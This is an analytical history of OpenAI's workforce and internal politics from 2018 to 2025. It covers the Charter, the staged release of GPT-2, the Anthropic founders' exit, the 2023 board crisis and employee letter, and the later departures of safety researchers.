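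OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, saying it reflected two years of work on strategy and feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. The company warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing in future. In the Charter's most unusual commitment, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

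Dario Amodei, who had joined in 2016 and led safety research before becoming vice president of research, argued for this clause. An early safety researcher could evidently shape the company's most important document. According to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, the clause was also Amodei's top safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019.

The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI for a profile that *MIT Technology Review* published in February 2020, when the company had about 120 employees. She found that Brockman could recite the Charter over lunch and that OpenAI tied pay to how well employees had absorbed it. Junior staff had to understand and internalise it, while the most senior had to uphold it, improve it and hold colleagues to it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits*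 (2020) described the Charter's status as quasi-religious.

In Harrison and Carroll's terms, this is strong socialisation by managers. It should have kept new arrivals from changing the founding norms. It also let the leadership decide what the norms meant in practice, because the people who set pay also judged whether a project fitted the Charter.

### A profit-making arm and a delayed model

According to OpenAI's own timeline, its leaders concluded in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. In March 2019 they created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investment. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

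Investors and employees had to agree that the Charter came before their financial interests. But employees could now hold a stake in the company's profits, which gave researchers, engineers and administrators a common interest besides the mission. Although they might disagree about parts of the Charter, they would mostly want their stake to gain value.

In February 2019, a month before the restructuring, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text. It published only a small version at first, citing the risk that people would use the full model for fake news, spam or impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after watching for misuse. Outside researchers criticised the delay as a publicity stunt or a break with open science. OpenAI's policy and safety staff had obtained a nine-month delay, though for a model that earned no money.

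People still dispute what OpenAI learned from this. Miles Brundage, who later headed policy research there, accused OpenAI in March 2025 of "rewriting history" in a company blog post about the release, according to Fortune (2025). He argued that the post's account pushed OpenAI towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The staged release had put more of the burden of proof on those who wanted to publish.

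In June 2020 OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, and began to offer it through a commercial service with an application process and limits on use. OpenAI kept the model's weights private, as some safety researchers would have wanted, but the service also gave the company customers and a reason to serve them quickly.

### Altman's "tribes"

Hao's 2020 profile of OpenAI, then a lab of 120 people, reports that the company's practice had drifted from its public ideals. According to a passage quoted in the forum post *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, competitiveness and pressure for funding had eroded transparency, openness and collaboration. Hao based the profile on nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and other experts. Many of those who had worked at OpenAI insisted on anonymity,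 some because they feared retaliation.

In November 2023, Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that Altman had called the company's factions "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff. Hao's later book, *Empire of AI*, describes three. Intelligibberish's summary of the book (2026) lists them as Exploratory Research, which pushed capabilities forward; Safety, which tried to prevent catastrophic risks; and Startup, which wanted to commercialise as fast as possible.

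Safety researchers were a recognised, named group, and the chief executive treated them as one interest among several. The official structure was slightly different. When OpenAI announced its profit-making arm in March 2019, it said it had around 100 people working in capabilities, safety and policy, none of which was a commercial area. If Hao's account is right, the Startup group consisted of people who shared a way of thinking but still worked in research and engineering, before OpenAI had much of a sales department to represent that view.

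Figures from 2022, slightly after this period, are a fair guide to the size of OpenAI's safety group. In the post *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, the OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton estimated that the organisation had about 100 capabilities researchers, 30 alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems do what people intend) and 15 policy researchers. Alignment researchers were therefore 21% of all researchers. Researchers were about half of the organisation, so alignment researchers were roughly 10% of employees, or 16% with policy researchers included.

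Hilton's impression, not based on a survey, was that only a minority of employees had joined mainly to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe that would end or permanently cripple civilisation. He thought significantly more had joined to reduce risk of some kind or to serve other principles in the Charter. By this account, preventing such a catastrophe was a minority cause at OpenAI even when most of its staff were researchers. The Charter may have hidden this, since people with quite different worries could all support it.

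### The departure of Anthropic's founders

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving after nearly five years. Daniela Amodei, the vice president of safety and policy, left too. The other five founders of Anthropic were:

- Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy work
- Tom Brown, the lead engineer on GPT-3
- Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks
- Sam McCandlish, who had worked on how models improve with scale
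- Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who had worked with OpenAI on the same question

Several colleagues followed within months, among them Amanda Askell, Benjamin Mann and Tom Henighan. The whole group came to about a dozen.

OpenAI's friendly announcement said that Dario Amodei and a handful of colleagues planned a project that would probably focus less on product development and more on research. Amodei gave a somewhat different reason in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He denied that the group had left over the Microsoft deal or because it opposed commercial products, and said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when one could leave with trusted colleagues and pursue one's own. In an earlier interview, he had described a group inside OpenAI that believed strongly that larger models would keep getting better and that scale alone would not make them safe.

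Trust was also a factor. Fortune (2025) reported that the Amodeis criticised both OpenAI and Altman after they left. The notes that the *New Yorker* obtained also seem to conflict with the claim that Microsoft was not a cause of their departure. But both could be true, since Amodei may have accepted the investment while objecting to particular terms or to how Altman handled them.

The share of OpenAI's safety and research staff who left depends on whom one counts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, had 31 authors, and at least eight of them went to Anthropic. Far fewer of the alignment researchers who had stayed closer to training models from human judgments went there. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) had nine authors, of whom only Dario Amodei was among Anthropic's founders. Another, Paul Christiano, left OpenAI in early 2021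 to start a separate research organisation.

| Group | Size | Went to Anthropic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the GPT-3 paper | 31 | 8 | 26% |
| Authors of the summarisation paper | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| All OpenAI staff, late 2020 (assumed) | 150 | about 12 | 8% |

These figures are proxies, and the last row uses an assumed headcount slightly above Hao's 120. Counting authors also leaves out people who worked on safety without writing either paper. Still, OpenAI lost perhaps a twelfth of its people but around a quarter of the team behind its most important model, as well as the two executives who had done most to represent safety in its leadership.

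The last of these losses probably did the most to change the balance. OpenAI put Mira Murati, who had overseen the launch of the commercial service, in charge of research, product and partnerships. Previously, Altman or the board had to settle disagreements between the heads of research and product. Now one executive would weigh both sides first. Alignment research recovered. Jan Leike arrived from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead it, and by Hilton's count 30 people at OpenAI worked on it the following year. But without a vice president, even a team of 30 can have less influence on a launch date than a team of ten that has one.

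### Influence before the hiring wave

Most of OpenAI's product, sales and marketing staff came later. Fortune (2024) reports that hundreds of them joined after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, about two years after the Amodeis left. The most damaging loss of senior safety staff in OpenAI's first five years therefore happened while it was still a small lab of mostly technical people, so these later hires can't have caused it by diluting early employees' influence.

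Early safety staff still had influence at OpenAI in 2018 and 2019, when they helped to write the Charter, delayed GPT-2 and held two vice presidencies. They lost influence while OpenAI took outside money and began to sell a product, decisions that were up to Altman, the other leaders and the board. This sequence fits the pattern of departures that Baron and colleagues found in young technology firms, though one case cannot confirm it. The Anthropic founders also had a strong positive reason to leave, because they believed they could build the same kind of models themselves.

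Their exit made OpenAI's later hiring matter more, because people who might have interviewed, trained and promoted its next few hundred employees were doing that work at Anthropic instead.

### Project Maven, a protest at a company of 85,000

During the same years, employees at Google, a far larger company, forced a change that neither DeepMind's researchers nor OpenAI's had managed. Google had a contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven* reports that in April 2018 more than 4,000 employees, some of them senior engineers, signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the project at once and adopt a general policy on building technology for the military. About a dozen employees resigned the following month.

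Alphabet had 85,050 employees at the end of March 2018, so about 4.7% of its workforce signed and roughly one employee in 7,000 resigned. The signatories still outnumbered OpenAI's entire staff at the time of Hao's visit by more than 30 to one, and they included people Google would have struggled to replace. DeepMind employees also protested, although the contract was not DeepMind's and its technology was already barred from military use.

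The signatories got a weaker version of both their demands. On 1 June, executives told staff that Google would not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018) reports that work would continue until the 18-month term ended in March 2019, and that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. A week later, Pichai published principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

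This result fits Oliver and Marwell's argument that the number of participants can matter more than their share of the group. Google also had little immediate revenue to lose by giving in, since the contract was worth a reported $9 million at first, though executives hoped for much more. The bad publicity threatened its ability to recruit researchers, many of whom came from universities and disliked military work.

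The protest depended on channels through which thousands of strangers could find one another. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google responded to the protest by cracking down on internal communication. She said it shut many mailing lists and its internal social network, and that staff now found it harder to organise.

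## 2021–2023: product hiring and the OpenAI staff letter

OpenAI's employees staged nothing comparable to the Maven protest, in which roughly 5% of Google's staff signed a letter, until November 2023, when about 97% of them signed one demanding the return of their chief executive. By then OpenAI had changed a great deal from the lab that Anthropic's founders had left three years earlier.

### From the API to ChatGPT

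OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface), which let other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list. It then needed more people to keep the service running, help customers and catch misuse.

Safety research also helped sell OpenAI's products. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for API customers. Alignment researchers had trained it on human ratings, and people usually preferred its answers to GPT-3's. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, used a similar method. Commercial work therefore didn't always reduce safety researchers' influence, because a technique that customers liked could reach every user.

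ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release. OpenAI began charging for a premium version in February 2023, released GPT-4 in March and started selling ChatGPT to large companies in August. A business with subscribers and corporate clients needs sales representatives, account managers and support staff, and a research lab has few of these.

In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, Altman said he spent a third of his time on hiring and still approved every new employee. At that year's pace, this would have meant approving at least ten people a week. Altman, an early member of OpenAI, therefore had the final say on who joined, but he was the chief executive and not someone from the safety teams.

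### At least half the staff were new

By The Information's headcounts of 375 in February 2023 and 770 in November, and if nobody had left in between, the newcomers' share of the staff in November would have been

(770 − 375) / 770 = 395 / 770 = 51%

So at least 51% of employees had been at OpenAI for about nine months or less when the board dismissed Altman. Any departures among the February staff would raise that figure. If attrition was 15% a year, as assumed earlier, about 332 of the February staff would have remained, and newcomers would have made up 57% of employees.

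Hilton estimated that alignment researchers made up roughly a tenth of OpenAI's staff in 2022. OpenAI would have needed to increase their number from 30 to 77 by November 2023 to keep that share.

### Disputes over releases

Much of the evidence about 2023 comes from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed his claims. The court therefore never decided whose account of 2023 was right. The witnesses testified under oath, but several had fallen out with Altman.

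One of them was Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports her testimony that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. OpenAI's lawyers pressed her on the huge amounts of computing power AI development requires. Campbell accepted that commercial products needed it but said the mission did not necessarily need it.

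Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), also thought that large investments in OpenAI had increased conflict over whether its pace suited its founding vision. Altman and Brockman wanted to commercialise faster, while Sutskever, the chief scientist, grew more worried about the nonprofit's mission. The release of GPT-4 frustrated alignment researchers working on longer-term problems.

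In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

The sharpest disputes were about whether executives had followed the company's safety procedures. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporter Keach Hagey's account, describes a disagreement over which GPT-4 features had the required safety approval. At the trial, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one.

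If these accounts are right, executives were bypassing safety checks, and employing a larger proportion of safety staff would not necessarily have stopped them. Growth may still have contributed, since more products meant more launches to review and more customers waiting for them.

### Friday to Sunday, 17–19 November

The six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders. The outsiders were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Murati, by then chief technology officer, had also told directors of her doubts about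 Altman. On 16 November Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive.

Employees found out about Altman's removal on Friday the 17th, at about the same time as the public. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. According to time-stamped headlines in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*, managers were preparing an all-staff meeting by 1:42 p.m. in San Francisco. *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (Giles, 2023) reports that Brockman quit within hours. The directors had removed him as chairman but wanted him to stay at the company.

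An internal memo to staff on Saturday morning attributed Altman's firing to a "breakdown in communication", not malfeasance. Fortune (2023) describes another staff memo that night and efforts by executives to pressure the board on Sunday. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, or the executive team would quit. The executives made this threat before the rest of the staff threatened to leave.

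The talks failed, and on Sunday evening the directors replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Sutskever told staff that Altman would definitely not return, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. Just before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI lab.

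### The letter and its signatories

According to Fortune (2023), staff signed the letter in the hours after they learned of Shear's appointment. By 6:49 on Monday morning, The Information had reported that employees were threatening to quit and that Sutskever had signed.

The signatories called the board incapable of overseeing OpenAI and demanded that all the directors resign and that Altman and Brockman return. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes their warning that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's new subsidiary if the board refused. Later in the letter, they said more firmly that they would do this "imminently" unless the directors resigned. The letter also recounts what "the leadership team" had privately proposed to the board, so whoever drafted it probably belonged to that team or had its help.

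Several outlets published counts as the list grew, including Engadget in *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), Silicon Republic (2023) and Good Morning America in *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). The highest count is in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a *Financial Times* report carried by The Irish Times. Where an outlet gives no time for its count, the table places the count by size.

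| Monday 20 November | Signatories | Share of 770 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning | 505 | 66% | Engadget |
| Published copy of the letter | 599 | 78% | Silicon Republic |
| By the afternoon | more than 700 | 91% | Engadget |
| No time given | at least 725 | 94% | Good Morning America |
| No time given | more than 737 | 96% | Maginative |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |

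The often-cited participation rate of about 95% matches a count in the 730s, before the final signatures came in. About two-thirds of the company had signed by early Monday morning. People must have called and messaged one another overnight to collect so many names.

The directors held out at first, but late on Tuesday they agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Hetzner (2023) reports in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* that Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers replaced Sutskever, Toner and McCauley on the board. D'Angelo stayed, so the signatories did not get the entirely new board they had demanded.

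The directors also faced pressure from outside the staff. Investors were considering a lawsuit, and Microsoft had committed $13 billion to the company. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a reprint of a *New York Times* reconstruction, describes Altman's allies lobbying from his house in San Francisco through social media and private messages. Still, a board can withstand angry investors more easily than the loss of nearly all of the company's staff.

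### Who did not sign

By the end of Monday, 23 employees had not signed the letter. Their names are not public. Some may have objected to it, and others may have been ill or on leave.

Support for the letter did not come only from newer employees, since nearly all the remaining staff from February signed too. If none of the 375 people employed in February had left, and all 23 non-signers were among them, 352 of the 375 (94%) would still have signed. With attrition of 15% a year, 332 would have remained, and at least 309 of them (93%) would have signed.

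Many safety researchers must also have signed. If OpenAI still had at least the 45 alignment and policy researchers Hilton counted in 2022, at least 22 of them signed the letter. Leike publicly called on the board to resign.

### Why they signed

Some employees admired Altman. He had approved their hiring and led the company through a very successful year, and many of them replied to his messages that weekend with hearts. But two of the best-known signatories had been among his critics. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had sometimes deceived her and others, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Employees could sign because they preferred Altman's return to the likely alternative, even if they didn't trust him.

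Employees could also see saving the company as a way to save its mission. The signatories accused the directors of undermining the mission and of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with" the mission. The directors may have had a point, since the Charter commits OpenAI to helping a safer rival under some conditions, but few people who had spent years building the company would have welcomed that reading.

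Employees also had a great deal of money at stake. OpenAI was in the middle of a tender offer, in which the investment firm Thrive Capital and possibly others would buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The offer was due to end in early December. Fortune (2023) reported that employees had not yet received the money and that the deal was almost certain to fail without Altman.

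In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for the claim that staff had acted solely for financial reasons. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, an article from the newsletter Obsolete, quotes a former employee who had signed the letter and called the lawyers' statement a blatant lie. "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included," the former employee wrote, recalling many conversations about how the crisis would affect the sale. The same person said many colleagues didn't really trust Altman but thought the company would die if they did not sign. This account supports the lawyers on the narrow point that money was not the only motive.

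The tender offer cannot directly explain all the signatures either. Someone who had joined in August would normally have had little or no stock to sell in December. Yet at least 94% of the people who had joined since February signed, even if all 23 non-signers came from that group. These newcomers did have salaries to protect and a stake in the future value of their stock.

Microsoft's promise of a job for everyone made the threat to leave much less risky for employees. The signatories cited it in the letter, and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, also offered to match the pay of anyone who left. Hetzner argues that Nadella's guarantee forced the board to act. Nadella testified in 2026 that he had made contingency plans to hire OpenAI's staff but had not demanded Altman's return, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The guarantee doesn't explain why employees wanted Altman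 back, since they could have gone to Microsoft without making any demands. Nobody had to carry out the threat, so it is unknown how many would have left.

Peer pressure probably mattered more as the list grew. A commenter on the Obsolete article claimed to have known a number of people who did not fully support the letter but signed under "overwhelming pressure", and guessed that they were a minority. LessWrong commenters with no inside knowledge suggested that nobody would want to be on a short, visible list of people who had not asked for the boss's return. That incentive was real, since only 23 employees had not signed by the time the letter had 747 signatures. McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". If those reports were true, some of the pressure came from Altman and Brockman themselves, who would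 benefit most.

This fits Granovetter's threshold model. This kind of pressure explains the last few hundred signatures better than the first few dozen, because few people had signed when the earliest signers added their names.

Finally, many employees were angry that the directors would not explain themselves. The directors may have stayed silent partly because some of the evidence had come from Murati, whom they had just put in charge. Staff had no way of knowing that, and saw only that the board had dismissed a successful chief executive in a few vague words and replaced his successor two days later. A commenter on LessWrong who worked in finance imagined an employee asking, "If this is how they treat the CEO, how will they treat me?" Without an explanation, even employees who had their own doubts about Altman had nothing to weigh against the risk of losing the company.

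The timing helps only a little in choosing between these explanations. The directors refused to explain themselves on Friday, but the letter did not spread until Sunday night. Anger alone might have produced it sooner, although on Saturday staff had reason to hope that private talks would bring Altman back. Shear's appointment ended that hope, and Microsoft's offer followed within hours, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the letter.

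The best-supported explanation for why most employees signed the letter is that they feared OpenAI would collapse. Some stood to lose a fortune, others their job or the work itself. Loyalty to Altman, anger and peer pressure also led people to sign, and Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees meant that signing carried little risk.

### Joint action on management's side

The letter shows that nearly all of a 770-person workforce could act together within a day, even though more than half were new. Unusually, the executives were on the same side as the staff. Employees who oppose their managers can expect less help with organising and are more likely to fear retaliation. A job guarantee is also easier to give to 770 people than to several thousand, so staff at a larger OpenAI might find it harder to repeat the threat.

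Joint action by a large workforce does not necessarily favour safety-focused staff. At OpenAI, it restored a chief executive whom the chief scientist and three other directors had voted to remove. The nonprofit had given those directors the power to put its mission ahead of profit, and employees helped defeat their most important attempt to use that power.

Many safety researchers signed because they, too, thought the company was about to fall apart, so the letter was not simply a vote against safety. Toner testified that the directors had acted because of concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and that there was no single cause. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety had not driven the dismissal.

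But the board's membership changed, and Campbell testified to worrying that the new members lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. Sutskever never regained his seat, and both he and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024.

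## 2024–2025: OpenAI's expansion and the departure of safety researchers

Calvin French-Owen joined OpenAI as a software engineer in May 2024, the month Sutskever and Leike left, and stayed until June 2025. He had previously founded a company, and at OpenAI he helped build Codex, an AI agent that writes software. In July 2025 he published an essay about his time there, *Reflections on OpenAI*. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog note with the same title, found the essay full of detail about the company's culture that he had not seen elsewhere.

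OpenAI had a little over 1,000 employees when French-Owen joined and over 3,000 a year later. By then he was in the top 30% by length of service, as Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* reports.

These figures allow a rough estimate of attrition. If 900 of 3,000 employees had been there at least as long as French-Owen, about nine in ten of the people already there when he joined were still there a year later, so attrition was around 10%. Because all the figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 25%, which includes the 15% assumed earlier.

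French-Owen had no quarrel with OpenAI. According to Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution*, he had found it hard to go from running his own firm to working among 3,000 people and wanted a fresh start. He never saw the small lab of the early years, but he pictured it as a kind of Los Alamos, where scientists and tinkerers happened to produce the most viral consumer app in history and then began selling to governments and businesses.

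### How work got done

French-Owen wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", including internal communication, reporting lines, hiring and shipping products. He found that culture varied between teams. Some sprinted all the time while others monitored long training runs, and research, applied engineering and sales worked to different timetables. In a company like this, a norm can persist in one team while most employees never encounter it.

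Almost all communication at OpenAI went through the chat service Slack, and French-Owen received only about ten emails while he worked there. OpenAI divided Slack into workspaces with different permissions and closely guarded its revenue and spending figures. French-Owen regularly read company news in the press before OpenAI announced it to staff. Employees who learn of a product that late have little chance to object to its release, although they can circulate a petition very quickly on Slack.

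When French-Owen asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one. A few people would start on an idea without asking permission, and others joined if it looked promising. Three or four Codex prototypes were circulating before OpenAI decided to launch the product. The launch team had eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people from sales and marketing, and a product manager. They built and released Codex in seven weeks.

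Under these conditions, a recent hire with a working prototype can have more influence than a veteran without one. This helps safety researchers who want to build a new test or filter, but is much less useful to those who want to delay a launch, which requires authority over other people's work, or who need large numbers of chips, which only executives can allocate.

French-Owen saw many people working on safety, mostly on what he called practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an outsider's instructions). Fewer worked on theoretical risks, such as AI systems that seek power or rapidly improve themselves. He thought OpenAI should publish more of its safety work.

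Critics who covered a longer period of the company's history were harsher. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an extract from Hao's book in *The Atlantic*. The extract draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees and argues that the altruistic OpenAI is gone, "if it ever existed". Hao's interviews cover far more people and more years than French-Owen's account of his own experience as an engineer. But her main evidence concerns Altman and the board in 2023, while French-Owen describes the daily work of engineers in 2024 and 2025. Both accounts can be right, because employees can care about safety in a company whose chief executive tries to bypass safety procedures.

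### New kinds of jobs

Nobody outside OpenAI has a reliable breakdown of its staff by role. Revelio Labs publishes a breakdown into finance, sales and engineering, but it relies on the same doubtful profiles as the firm's headcounts. Reporters and former employees provide a less complete but more trustworthy picture.

*OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the hundreds of people who joined after ChatGPT's release often had backgrounds in product, sales or marketing. Earlier employees had mostly come from AI research or the safety community. OpenAI's leadership shifted the same way in 2024, when the company hired Sarah Friar as chief financial officer, Kevin Weil as chief product officer and Irina Kofman, a former Meta executive, to run strategic initiatives.

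A passage from French-Owen's essay, copied in Hasnain's *Reflections on OpenAI*, describes a "very significant" flow of engineers from Meta to OpenAI. These engineers had built a version of TAO, one of Meta's internal data systems, and other core parts of OpenAI's infrastructure also reminded French-Owen of Meta's. These technical habits show that a large group from one employer can reproduce its old ways of working at a fast-growing lab, but they don't show that the engineers also brought Meta's attitude to risk.

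OpenAI's policy work also changed. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at the company from 2022 to April 2024, described the plan he remembered from 2022. Companies would test for long-term risks and voluntarily promise to act if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and lawmakers could then base laws on those promises. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. Kokotajlo called this "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan. He also said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI.

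According to Simo's *Joining OpenAI at 10*, the products that most new staff worked on had 800 million weekly users and a million business customers by late 2025. Simo, who had recently joined senior management, was struck by how firmly OpenAI had remained committed to research, safety and its mission. But an executive has an incentive to write this, and Simo had not seen the company in its earlier years.

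### Superalignment and the promised fifth

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. OpenAI had promised it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to that.

One of the six said that nobody had defined how to measure the 20%. It could mean 20% of the computing power in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, a team that had received 1% by May 2024 would have been on schedule. The promise also covered only the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even if the company had kept it, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI acquired more chips.

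OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews. According to Kahn's sources, executives routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. These refusals are harder to explain away than OpenAI's failure to give the team the promised percentage of its computing power. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Murati had been in charge of research since the end of 2020, so the decisions did not come from a wave of newcomers.

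Five of the six sources said the shortage of computing power grew worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman, while the sixth said it had existed from the start. Sutskever did not return to work or help direct the team after November 2023, though he did not formally leave until May 2024. The sources thought he was the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. The team published one notable study in December 2023, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

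Leike resigned within days of Sutskever. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was dissolving the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

### The end of AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage had worked at OpenAI for over six years when he left in October 2024. He led a team called AGI Readiness and advised executives and the board on whether OpenAI and the wider world were prepared for more capable AI. OpenAI broke up the team when he left. Its economists moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and its other members joined various teams. Some projects went to a Mission Alignment team that Josh Achiam was setting up.

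Brundage gave milder reasons for leaving than Leike had. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry, and had already given OpenAI's leaders much of the advice he had to offer. He thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, a view he said OpenAI's leadership would not find controversial. He also encouraged most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to take it. *End of an Era*, in the newsletter Obsolete, interpreted parts of his post as hints of larger frustrations.

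Rosie Campbell, a member of the team since 2021, left OpenAI in 2024 after the company disbanded the team. The Mendocino Voice reports her testimony that the team had been particularly worried about a few companies gaining disproportionate power. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a news report on the 2026 trial, says she also told the court that colleagues had often discussed AGI and safety in 2021, before OpenAI's focus moved from research to products.

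Safety staff also had little time to examine new models. Sources told Fortune (2024) that the staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Murati often had to settle arguments between the researchers who wanted more caution and the commercial team. She left that September.

### How many had gone

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety, meaning research to keep future systems from causing a catastrophe, and that only about 16 remained, a loss of about 47%. Obsolete later wrote that more than half had left, which slightly overstates his figure.

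Kokotajlo named several of them, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and John Schulman, a co-founder who had helped to create ChatGPT. His estimate needs some caution because he was a critic of the company and had himself left in April. Who counts as a safety researcher is also a matter of judgement, since Goldman had written in May that "many dozens" of employees still worked on AI safety of some kind. But Kokotajlo's starting figure is plausible because it matches Hilton's count of alignment researchers in 2022. If people had left at the same rate across all of OpenAI, the company would have lost hundreds of them within months, which French-Owen's tenure ranking rules out.

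*OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that Schulman's exit in August 2024 left OpenAI with three of its 11 founders. Two of the three were Altman and Brockman, and Brockman had just begun a sabbatical. OpenAI's founders had left at about the normal rate for employees of a young technology company. Over the more than eight and a half years since OpenAI began, a group of 11 that lost 15% of its members every year would have shrunk to 2.7, and at the 13% average for the Stanford firms it would have shrunk to 3.3. It was more unusual that Sutskever and Schulman, two of OpenAI's most senior scientists, left within three months of each other. Schulman moved to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on research, and wrote that the teams he was leaving would thrive without him.

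Safety researchers kept leaving. Steven Adler announced his departure in January 2025 and called the race to build AGI a risky gamble, Fortune (2025) reported.

### OpenAI's reply

After the May resignations, OpenAI said it had moved safety work closer to the rest of its research by folding the Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes thought the change might help, although he agreed that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work alongside the people training a model can find problems earlier and get a fix into the product, as the alignment team did with InstructGPT. But they lose a leader who can ask for chips on their behalf, and their new manager may have a launch date to meet.

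Altman and Brockman defended relying less on theory about future systems and more on rigorous testing of models under development, with "a very tight feedback loop". In May 2024 OpenAI set up a committee to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions, and in August Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI security, joined the board. Brundage called recent additions to the board "steps in the right direction". A spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

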